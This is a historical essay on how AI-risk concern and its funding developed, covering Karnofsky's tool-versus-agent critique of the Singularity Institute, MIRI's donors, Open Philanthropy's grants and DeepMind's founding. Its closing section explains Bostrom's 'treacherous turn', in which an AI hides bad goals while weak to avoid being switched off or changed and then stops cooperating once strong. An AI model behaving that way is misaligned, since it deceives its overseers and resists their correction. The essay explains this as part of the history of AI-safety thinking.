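Karnofsky began to look at the institute more seriously in 2011, mostly in his own time. GiveWell was planning GiveWell Labs, which would consider charities that did not fit its usual tests. In February, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute about everything it was doing. One of Vassar's ideas was a panel of eminent experts who would make sense of the research on subjects like nutrition. Karnofsky came away thinking that the institute had no use for more money. Its representatives later implied that it could use more, but did not specify how they would spend it.

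In May Karnofsky talked to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Amodei, who was sceptical, joined the call. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. According to the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Amodei thought there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, so trying to defuse it could set it off. Karnofsky said designing safe AI so early was a bit like designing Facebook before anyone had built a computer.

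They continued by email over the following days, and Karnofsky described a kind of AI that seemed to avoid the problem. It would take some data and a possible action, predict the result and print the prediction. He compared it to Google Maps, which shows a driver the best route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple program that acted on the answers. The program might repeatedly query it for what to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that his predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world, and he did not see how the institute's research would help with that.

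### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) posted his full case, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, on LessWrong on 11 May. Amodei, Beckstead, the donor Cari Tuna and Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had commented on a draft. Karnofsky first summarised the institute's argument as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an AI that people could not stop from pursuing its goals. Because human values are a tiny part of the range of possible values, the AI would wipe out humanity unless somebody had worked out in advance how to make its goals "Friendly".

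His first objection accepted most of this but argued that it counted against the institute. Karnofsky imagined that its researchers had built the machine, were sure they had a proof that its goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they switched it on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving that codes are secure, and they still find mistakes in the proofs or in their definitions of security. By the institute's own reasoning, one such small mistake could kill everyone.

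The second objection developed the idea from the emails. A "tool" and an "agent" both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then shows a person the action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so we should expect the same of advanced AI. He thought a powerful tool would be much safer than an agent, and could even help people work out how to build a safe agent. The institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, and was encouraging people to build one. He thought that its work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk.

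He also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many assumptions. If specialised programs improved gradually, the world might be unrecognisable by the time anyone built a general AI, and existing theories would be useless. "Intelligent" and "friendly" might also be hard to separate, since programmers judged systems like Siri by how helpful they were. He gave more than 90% odds that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

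The rest of Karnofsky's critique concerned the organisation. Its staff had won few impressive endorsements, and its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views. It avoided projects whose success outsiders could judge, such as a commercial product. Its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements to back this up. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought writing well about rationality no more proved that someone was rational than writing good essays on basketball proved that they could play. Staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. The 2009 theft also bothered him, because it came to 22% of that year's budget.

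He advised donors to keep their money for now, perhaps in a fund reserved for existential risk, which he considered a promising area in general. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

The post was very popular with the people it criticised. Issa Rice, who later compiled the timelines, remembers it becoming the "most upvoted LW post ever".

### What the institute conceded and what it disputed

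Muehlhauser had already told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute had lacked a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, all basics he had found described in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he took over and telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

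Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He had hoped that others would manage it while he wrote and did research, but they hadn't succeeded either. Another commenter recalled offering to help and being told they were "too competent" to waste their time working there. One reader concluded that if the staff had ignored the basic books on running a charity, they might also have ignored the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

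In a longer reply, Muehlhauser admitted that many of the institute's arguments were vague, that it had not tried hard to get endorsements, and that its staff, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. He defended the time they had spent on blogs and conferences, saying that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a community to find either. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely difficult, so the first objection mattered only if tools were a safer alternative.

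Yudkowsky answered that question separately. He argued that the dangers of "just show people the plan" appear when a programmer has to turn that safe-sounding phrase into mathematics. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports, with 99.999% confidence, that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. He also argued that explanations would not reliably protect people. When a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, for example, the true explanation is a search through billions of positions.

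He also denied that most software waits for permission, pointing out that cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs buy shares in microseconds. Many eminent people had proposed solutions to the problem of dangerous AI, and none of those he listed had thought tools were the obvious one. He argued that the institute was therefore hardly negligent for not having discussed tools. He thought specialists in Friendly AI should work out which designs were safer, whether they ended up building a tool or an agent.

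This was a good answer to the claim that tools make the research unnecessary, but it did less to show that the institute was the right place for that research. Karnofsky thanked both men, but insisted that the more broadly an organisation defines its mission, the more impressive its people need to be. He also rejected the view that existential risk should dominate every other concern.

Effective altruists were still arguing about tools and agents eleven years later. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become far more general than Karnofsky expected without becoming an agent, while another thought it was clearly becoming one. AI companies have since turned their models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Muehlhauser had warned in 2012 that they would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

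### How Karnofsky changed his mind

According to Karnofsky, he had been sceptical mainly because he expected that if the danger were real, people with the right knowledge would be worried about it, and hardly any were. He supposed that computer scientists had a strong counterargument they weren't bothering to explain. His best guess was that it was the difference between tools and agents.

The critique itself gives a different impression. His own objections come first and take up most of the space, and the lack of endorsements is one of several complaints about the organisation. He may have cared more about the experts than he let readers see, or they may have come to seem more important to him later, because they were what changed.

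In 2013 GiveWell moved to San Francisco, where Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no counterargument, and were just not interested in the subject or afraid of looking foolish if they discussed it. He was also still questioning the institute, by then called MIRI. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) later published, he asked its leaders what each staff member was actually doing.

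Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk in January of that year. Karnofsky told the other two that he was interested in global catastrophes and did not believe in a sharp line between them and existential risks. He later cited the conversation as one that had corrected his picture of them. He had associated their supporters with Pascal's Mugging, but learned that the key people at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute thought the dangers had a substantial probability, of at least 1% or 10%, and could give reasons.

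That month Karnofsky's team also began a brief investigation of AI risk. In June 2014, he wrote that he did not know whether researchers were inactive for good reason or despite a reasonable chance that they could help, though he guessed the latter.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* led to what Karnofsky called the "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of the researchers used his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015 settled the matter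 for him.

Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's technical case. With reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, it looked easier to make an agent than a tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had assumed that people could see how a tool reached its conclusions.

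Karnofsky still had to decide whether AI was a good cause for a donor. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, and he worried that the events that had persuaded him had also persuaded everyone else. Elon Musk had just given money for research, so perhaps the field no longer needed help. During 2015 Open Philanthropy studied the proposals that Musk's gift had attracted, decided to fund some of the work, and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. Early in 2016 he argued that the cause was an outstanding opportunity.

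That September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and that this was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. He thought it right for one person's opinions to matter so much because the organisation had deliberately given its leaders that power. He now believed that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

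### Did the evidence persuade him, or his friends?

Karnofsky expected people to ask whether a new social circle had changed his mind. He called it a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy and knew the community much better than he did. Amodei and the AI researcher Paul Christiano were also his housemates at one time. Critics think he understated the influence of this circle. In their view, he lived and worked among people who worried about AI and, as people usually do, came to share their worry.

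The earlier documents are evidence against the simplest version of that story. Beckstead had argued with Karnofsky in public in 2010 and read the draft of his critique in 2012, and Karnofsky published it anyway. Amodei had been on Karnofsky's side of the argument in 2011. Karnofsky also didn't adopt everything his new friends believed. In 2016 he still rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations would be irrational to give to GiveWell's top charities, and he thought even the effective altruists he most admired gave too little attention to practical feedback.

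But much of his evidence also came from friends. He learned what AI researchers thought partly from friends in the field, who described their colleagues to him. He admitted that he had become more willing to trust an argument because effective altruists made it, and Shulman's reasoning especially impressed him. He acknowledged that his opinion of the community had improved because it seemed to have been right about AI, and that this better opinion in turn led him to take AI more seriously.

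*Superintelligence* illustrates the difficulty. He said the book contained little that he had not heard from MIRI. The new evidence was the reaction to it, from which he learned that respectable people took the argument seriously and that critics had no devastating reply. Given what he had believed about experts, it was reasonable to learn from how people reacted, but their reaction was not evidence about machines.

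Private notes from 2013 and 2014 could help distinguish between the explanations if they recorded how worried he was before and after he met researchers, read the reviews of the book or moved in with Beckstead. It would also help to know whether colleagues who saw the same evidence but had different friends reached the same conclusion. The public record contains only a few firm pieces of evidence. One is his guess of June 2014, which came before the book was published, so the book's reception strengthened a suspicion he already had. The subject was still open in December 2025, the date the EA Forum gives for a post in which Yudkowsky invited readers to contradict his view of what Open Philanthropy used to believe about AI.

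### Other members who changed their minds

Many effective altruists made a similar move, though most did not. In a 2019 survey, 42% said they had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of those, or a little over a fifth of the total, had moved to the long-term future or existential risk. The figures don't show why they moved, or how many had AI in mind. One member later described making this move in three steps between 2011 and 2022. At first they agreed that future people mattered but saw no practical way to help them. Later they saw some ways, and finally they decided the problem was important enough to try to solve.

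Julia Wise, a long-standing effective altruist, spoke more openly about the part friends can play. She read about AI risk on LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and didn't want anyone to spend money on it, because she was committed to global health and didn't want the competition. Giving to MIRI seemed to be the only thing a donor could do, and she didn't understand how its work would help. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys", and she didn't feel at home among them.

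In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's who had worked at MIRI in its early days became alarmed about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, and Wise thought of her as one of "My People". Wise began to take the danger seriously. When she looked again at what people were doing about it, she found more projects than before, including policy work that was easier for her to follow. Having children had also made her care more about the future.

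Wise called this "far from an ideal decision-making process". She had waited for someone she could identify with, while Karnofsky had waited for experts. Neither was convinced by the argument when they first heard it, and both changed their minds when different people began to make it. Wise did not conclude that she should have trusted LessWrong from the start. Its members were also enthusiastic about cryonics, which she still thinks deserves much less attention than AI safety. She kept donating to global health and to building the effective altruism community, partly because other donors had already funded most of the obvious AI work by the time she wanted to help.

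## Who paid for the early work?

In April 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the Singularity Institute could now accept tax-deductible donations (*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, 2001). At first, though, he depended on two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supported his $24,000-a-year research fellowship and let him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002, Brian Atkins announced that a long series of personal financial problems had forced them to stop.

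In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked the list for help. An earlier donor had paid for another four months. After that he would live on his savings, and then look for a job that left him enough mental energy to do some work on the Singularity, an outcome he said he would consider a failure. He expected little from big foundations because their interests were too narrow, they took months to decide, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought his best hope was a wealthy individual, or a small foundation whose founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone. Nearly all the large donors of the next fifteen years fit this description.

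Hal Finney replied the same day. He suggested that Yudkowsky list what he had accomplished in the past year or two and compare it with his goals, because anyone thinking of funding him would want to know. Karnofsky asked the institute for much the same thing in 2011.

Small donors kept the institute going in the meantime. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, thanked everyone who had given in March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Five people gave monthly, including three who gave $10 each, and two more gave $200 once. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was about $9,160, and Evans provided three quarters of it. Emerson also wanted major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and had one pledge of $2,000 so far.

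### Thiel, Tallinn and a few others

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, made his first large contribution in the winter of 2005–06. According to Rice's timeline of the institute, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000.

In 2011 a LessWrong reader who was wondering whether to donate went through the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. The reader wrote in *SIAI* (2011) that they had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts, but Thiel and several other big donors had provided most of the money. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000.

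Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a longevity website, gives a higher figure for that year, crediting Thiel with $200,000, half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. A donor who promises to match gifts may pay less than the maximum, or pay in a later year, so the filings are a better guide to what the institute received.

When GiveWell interviewed the institute in February 2011, its staff estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. By those estimates, he provided between 36% and 50% of its income. Both sides knew the estimates were rough, and the institute's tax filing for 2010 shows a higher income of $914,898, which would lower his share to 27%. Karnofsky also noted that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000 and Salamon $36,000, while some visiting fellows got only room and board.

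The institute also tried to raise money through its Facebook page. In the comments on *SIAI*, Louie Helm, who coordinated the institute's volunteers, urged readers to donate there. The page had raised $9,606.01, which made it roughly the 350th most popular cause on the site.

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn, who had helped develop Skype, spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to its argument, and became a donor when he couldn't find one. He and Evans then matched donations up to $125,000 between December 2010 and January 2011. Even with his support, fundraising wasn't easy. In the last days of 2011 the institute quoted his praise in an appeal on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). One reader responded by emptying an "altruism chip jar" and sending $1,850.

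MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, credits Tallinn with $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. The totals are almost equal, but about a third of Tallinn's is recent, since an earlier version of the list credits him with only $1,085,447. His figure also includes matching funds that his gifts attracted, so it overstates what he paid himself. Evans, who sent $7,000 in 2004, was credited with $639,196 by 2026 and had chaired the board for years.

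### How small the institute was

The figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the institute's tax filings. The institute told GiveWell that its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
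| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 |

Donations are a better measure of support than total income, which includes about $330,000 in 2012 and $370,000 in 2013 from selling assets. In 2014 MIRI lost money on such sales, so its donations exceed its income for that year. Donations doubled between 2011 and 2013 and then grew slowly. The large increase came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million and people who had made money from cryptocurrency began to give large sums. If MIRI counted the whole grant in that year's income, the grant made up nearly two thirds of donations.

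These accounts cover only MIRI. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had money from James Martin and from academic grants. But MIRI's income shows how little its supporters could raise for a cause they thought might decide the future of humanity.

### Was Musk's gift the first major funding?

In January 2015 Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded the year before. The institute ran an open competition, received nearly 300 applications and in July awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million of that, so Musk's share of the first round was about $5.8 million.

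In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) calls Musk's donation the "first major funding for technical work on AI safety" but doesn't give the amount. Just before this, he says Musk would soon become a donor to Bostrom's institute, so a reader could easily think the whole donation went to Oxford.

Ough is right about the scale of Musk's gift. MIRI's total income from 2010 to 2014 was about $6.3 million, and Musk promised more than that in a single gift. Much of MIRI's earlier money had also paid for conferences and rationality training. Musk's gift went to dozens of research teams. Many were at universities whose staff had never applied for an AI safety grant because hardly any existed.

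Musk paid for the first large open competition in AI safety research, but other donors had already paid for technical work. MIRI decided in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, and spent about $1.65 million in 2013 and 2014, some of it on administration. Thiel, Tallinn and many smaller donors had funded MIRI. Bostrom's institute had also hired two people to work on technical safety in 2011 and 2012. Not all of Musk's money went to technical research. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint centre with Cambridge on AI strategy and policy.

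MIRI's summer appeal in 2015 raised about two and a half times as much as its grant from Musk's gift. MIRI's earlier list of contributors shows $250,252 from the Future of Life Institute, and Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* dates funding of about that size to 2015. Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, reported that the summer appeal had raised $631,957 from 263 donors. It was MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then.

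### How GiveWell found its largest donors

Moskovitz and Tuna promised in 2010 to give away most of their fortune. Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, took charge of the giving and set up their foundation, Good Ventures. She needed advice on where to give, and GiveWell had researchers who were used to comparing charities, but its readers had far less money than she did. Tuna got to know GiveWell's founders and joined its board in April 2011.

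That September GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs. GiveWell's main recommendations were charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that distributed malaria nets. This advice was easy for ordinary donors to follow but too narrow for a foundation with billions of dollars, which could also fund scientific research, political campaigns or new organisations. The Labs team compared whole fields by their importance, tractability and neglectedness.

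GiveWell and Good Ventures announced their partnership in June 2012, and in August 2014 they renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. Its staff investigated and recommended grants, while Good Ventures supplied most of the money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, although Karnofsky still led it and Tuna remained closely involved.

Money felt scarce for longer in the rest of the movement. A journalist for Vox recalled asking the organisers of a 2015 effective altruism conference to pay for a flight and hotel, as is usual for journalists who speak at events. They said they were short of cash, and the journalist felt ashamed of having requested a plane ticket from people devoted to buying malaria nets. Vox describes Moskovitz and Tuna as by far the movement's largest donors until Sam Bankman-Fried began giving.

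### Open Philanthropy's first grants for AI

Open Philanthropy usually published the size of a grant together with the reasons for it. Its main early grants for AI safety were:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for the competition | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
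| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $2.0 million |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang's group at Stanford | $1.3 million |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI came four years after Karnofsky had advised donors not to fund it. Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It had asked outside experts to review several papers, and the reviews left its staff unimpressed with the work. It made the grant partly because MIRI had drawn attention to AI safety before others did. The following year it gave much more, after a respected machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody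 has yet proved or disproved.

The grant to OpenAI was larger than all the others in the table combined, and nearly twice MIRI's total income from 2010 to 2017. OpenAI was a non-profit whose backers had already promised it up to $1 billion, so it needed the money less than MIRI did. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he could take part in decisions about safety.

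The grant page also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Amodei and Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict of interest but did not remove it. A funder without these ties might have valued the board seat just as highly, but its judgement would have been easier to trust.

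### Did the donors choose the ideas?

Critics of both movements argue that a handful of rich people decided which ideas survived. Donors could have done this without giving orders, simply by choosing whom to fund. Many people had theories about the future around 2000, but most had to earn a living some other way. Yudkowsky could work on his full time because the Atkinses paid him to, and he nearly lost that support in 2002. If Thiel had found another group of futurists more interesting, the institute might have remained a mailing list.

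Donors also held formal power at the institute. In the comments on *SIAI*, a reader who knew its affairs wrote that the board in 2011, after a major turnover, consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three people who had recently made large donations. Small charities often put donors on their boards, and after the theft of 2009 these members had good reason to watch the bank accounts closely, but they also held a majority at an organisation that depended on large gifts.

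Defenders answer that the ideas came before the money. Yudkowsky announced his plan for a superintelligence in January 2000, six years before Thiel's matching fund. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk three years before Martin's gift to Oxford and more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. They also point out that nobody else was willing to pay. Yudkowsky's account of the foundations in 2002 supports this, though he had an obvious interest in blaming their caution rather than his own proposal. Finney's reply suggests another explanation, that Yudkowsky had not yet given funders enough to judge.

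The ideas existed before donors funded them, so donors did not invent them. But the critics mainly argue that donors selected which ideas to support, and the dates don't rule that out. A better test would compare ideas that received money with similar ideas that did not. The record offers only a few such cases, and they support different conclusions.

The institute dropped Flare, its programming language, in 2003, soon after the Atkinses stopped paying. The lost funding may have been one reason, though Brian Atkins had written that his decision should not affect the institute's plans. Another may have been that Yudkowsky had decided the language was the wrong problem to solve, as the institute's staff later told Karnofsky.

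Vassar left the institute in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, which offered wealthy patients personal reviews of the medical literature. Its aim resembled that of the panel of experts he had proposed. Tallinn and Thiel, two of the institute's most important donors, both backed the company. Thiel put in $500,000, about twice what he had given the institute in a year. MetaMed closed after about three years, while the institute's work on AI lasted, so the two donors' money was not enough to sustain an idea.

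Open Philanthropy also paid people who disagreed with one another. In 2016 it gave about $277,000 for work by Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 and still expected AI to develop more gradually than Yudkowsky did. Most of its early grants went to academics and to OpenAI, whose researchers worked on systems that learn from data rather than on MIRI's mathematics. MIRI could still pursue its own approach, but the grants helped other approaches grow much faster. This is the strongest evidence that donors shaped the field, though it is evidence that they influenced how many people worked on each idea, not what those people believed.

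Vox connects the movement's growing wealth with its turn towards longtermism. The two happened together, so the timing does not show which caused the other. Karnofsky changed his mind about AI before Open Philanthropy made its large AI grants. But once a major funder pays well for work on a problem, ambitious people have a reason to find that problem important, even if nobody asks them to.

### What happened when Thiel turned against them

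Thiel later became a harsh critic of the people he had funded. McGill (2025), in the blog post *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, repeats the journalist Keach Hagey's report that in 2023 Thiel warned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in the danger of AI. In lectures in 2025, Thiel described the Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

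The community neither followed Thiel nor moderated its warnings, which is evidence that he did not control it. By 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development. Thiel's complaint to Altman even suggests that Yudkowsky, whom Thiel had funded, had influenced a company in which Thiel had taken an interest.

But the test is weaker than it looks, because Thiel was no longer giving money that he could withdraw. The earlier version of MIRI's list ranks the supporters who had given since 2015. The Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000 would have placed it third, but it does not appear, so Thiel had stopped giving by about 2015. MIRI's income then rose without him. His break shows that he had no lasting hold over what the community believed, but it is weak evidence about the years around 2007, when the institute relied on three donors and would have found it much harder to lose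 one.

The same is true of Open Philanthropy, whose support was far larger. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts its grants to MIRI at over $14.7 million by July 2022, and by April 2026 the total had risen only to $15.9 million. MIRI's total donations fell to $595,907 in 2024, when it spent $6.5 million, but it could afford this because it had received nearly $26 million in 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists several of its largest donors as investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, one of whom gave in both 2018 and 2021. MIRI could therefore keep calling for a halt to advanced AI for several years without persuading Open Philanthropy or anyone else to fund it.

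## How did the worry reach the founders of AI companies?

Thiel also invested in a company that wanted to build the kind of machine Yudkowsky feared. The company, DeepMind, set out in London in 2010 to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do practically any mental task a person can. One of its three founders, Shane Legg, had expected AGI since about 2001, when he read a book by Ray Kurzweil while working as a software engineer. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He worked out that during the 2020s a program could learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. According to TIME, he took the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 to study AI.

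Legg knew the Singularity Institute's circle well. He had worked for Goertzel, the institute's Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize, and in 2008 he had warned Yudkowsky that a cautious team would finish second. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He also thought the warnings could backfire, because by the time most researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

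### How DeepMind found its first investor

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and computer game designer, was studying how the brain remembers. The two of them and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's youth, needed someone to pay for years of research without a product. Thiel, who funded the Singularity Summits, was an obvious person to try.

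The journalist Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis gave a talk on using neuroscience to build AGI at the Summit in August 2010. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money* that Hassabis met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, where Hassabis saw a chessboard. Hassabis told them that he had prepared for a year and had planned to use chess to get Thiel's attention.

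Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, includes both the conference and Thiel's house in his version. In the talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Hassabis catches Thiel's interest at the conference with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invites him home, and Hassabis pitches his business there the next day. This is probably close to what happened, though it moves the chess remark from the house to the conference.

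Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, according to Metz and colleagues. *Book Review*, an essay about Mallaby's biography, adds that Legg had introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. When Mallaby told the story aloud, he left out both Legg and Yudkowsky and focused on a clever opening line. The longer version matters more for this history because in it the best-known critic of building AI too soon helped an AI company find its first major backer. None of these accounts explains why Yudkowsky helped.

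Thiel and his fund invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the £2 million that Hodson says DeepMind raised. Mallaby says this bought half the company. Hodson reports that the early investors earned a 5,000% return when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million. On $2.25 million, that is a profit of about $113 million, far less than half the sale price, so either later investors had diluted Thiel's share or it was never half.

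Thiel's fears differed from Yudkowsky's. At the 2009 Summit he had said he was most worried that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He was one of the Singularity Institute's largest donors, but he was also paying to speed up the Singularity, which the institute wanted to delay until it was safe.

DeepMind's founders saw no conflict between worrying about the technology and building it, because they believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the harms without stopping or pausing. Legg brought up the risks with job applicants to see whether they could take the idea seriously. Hiring people to work on the problem was harder. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, Legg recalled that the first person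 DeepMind hired for safety, in about 2013, would work on it only part-time for fear of hurting his career. Legg also said the company had "always had an AGI safety group", but for the first three years that group can't have been much more than Legg and any colleagues who shared his interest.

### Musk's lunch and Google's purchase

About two years after finding Thiel, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. They later had lunch in the cafeteria at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis agreed that this would work, unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that and fell silent.

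According to Metz and colleagues, Musk then invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Mallaby goes straight from the silence to Musk's later attempt to buy the whole company, when Google was already bidding. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, adds that Musk had boasted about his investment to Larry Page, the head of Google, and may have helped interest Google in DeepMind.

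Hassabis and the other founders wanted any buyer to promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI DeepMind built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and completed the purchase in January 2014. Reports of the price range from $600 million to $658 million. Mallaby says Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk lacked the computers the research needed. The LessWrong reviewer found that other accounts conflict over which buyer would have left DeepMind more independent.

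The founders gave up money for the promises, which shows that they cared about more than the price. The practical effect of the promises is harder to judge. Hodson reported that a contract gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, but the members' names were secret, although a source said that all three founders were on the board.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Musk had therefore heard the warning from the head of an AI company before he read it in a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. It brought together the arguments about goals that he had already published and asked how much time people would have to correct a mistake. Bostrom expressed the speed of an AI's improvement as a ratio:

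rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into the design, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the top of the fraction grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, the effort grows with the AI's own intelligence, I, and can be written as c × I for some constant c. If recalcitrance stays fixed at R, then

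dI/dt = (c ÷ R) × I

and intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement makes the next one proportionately harder, so that R rises in step with I, the two cancel out and progress is merely steady. This was the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson in a more compact form, and Bostrom could not measure R either. He thought a fast takeoff likely enough that people should prepare for it, because the first system to get far ahead might be able to prevent any rival from catching up.

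Bostrom also explained why testing might not help. An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, since its makers would otherwise switch it off or change it. It could stop cooperating once it was strong enough to resist them, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". If he was right, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of good goals, and researchers would have to work out how to control a powerful AI before anyone built one.

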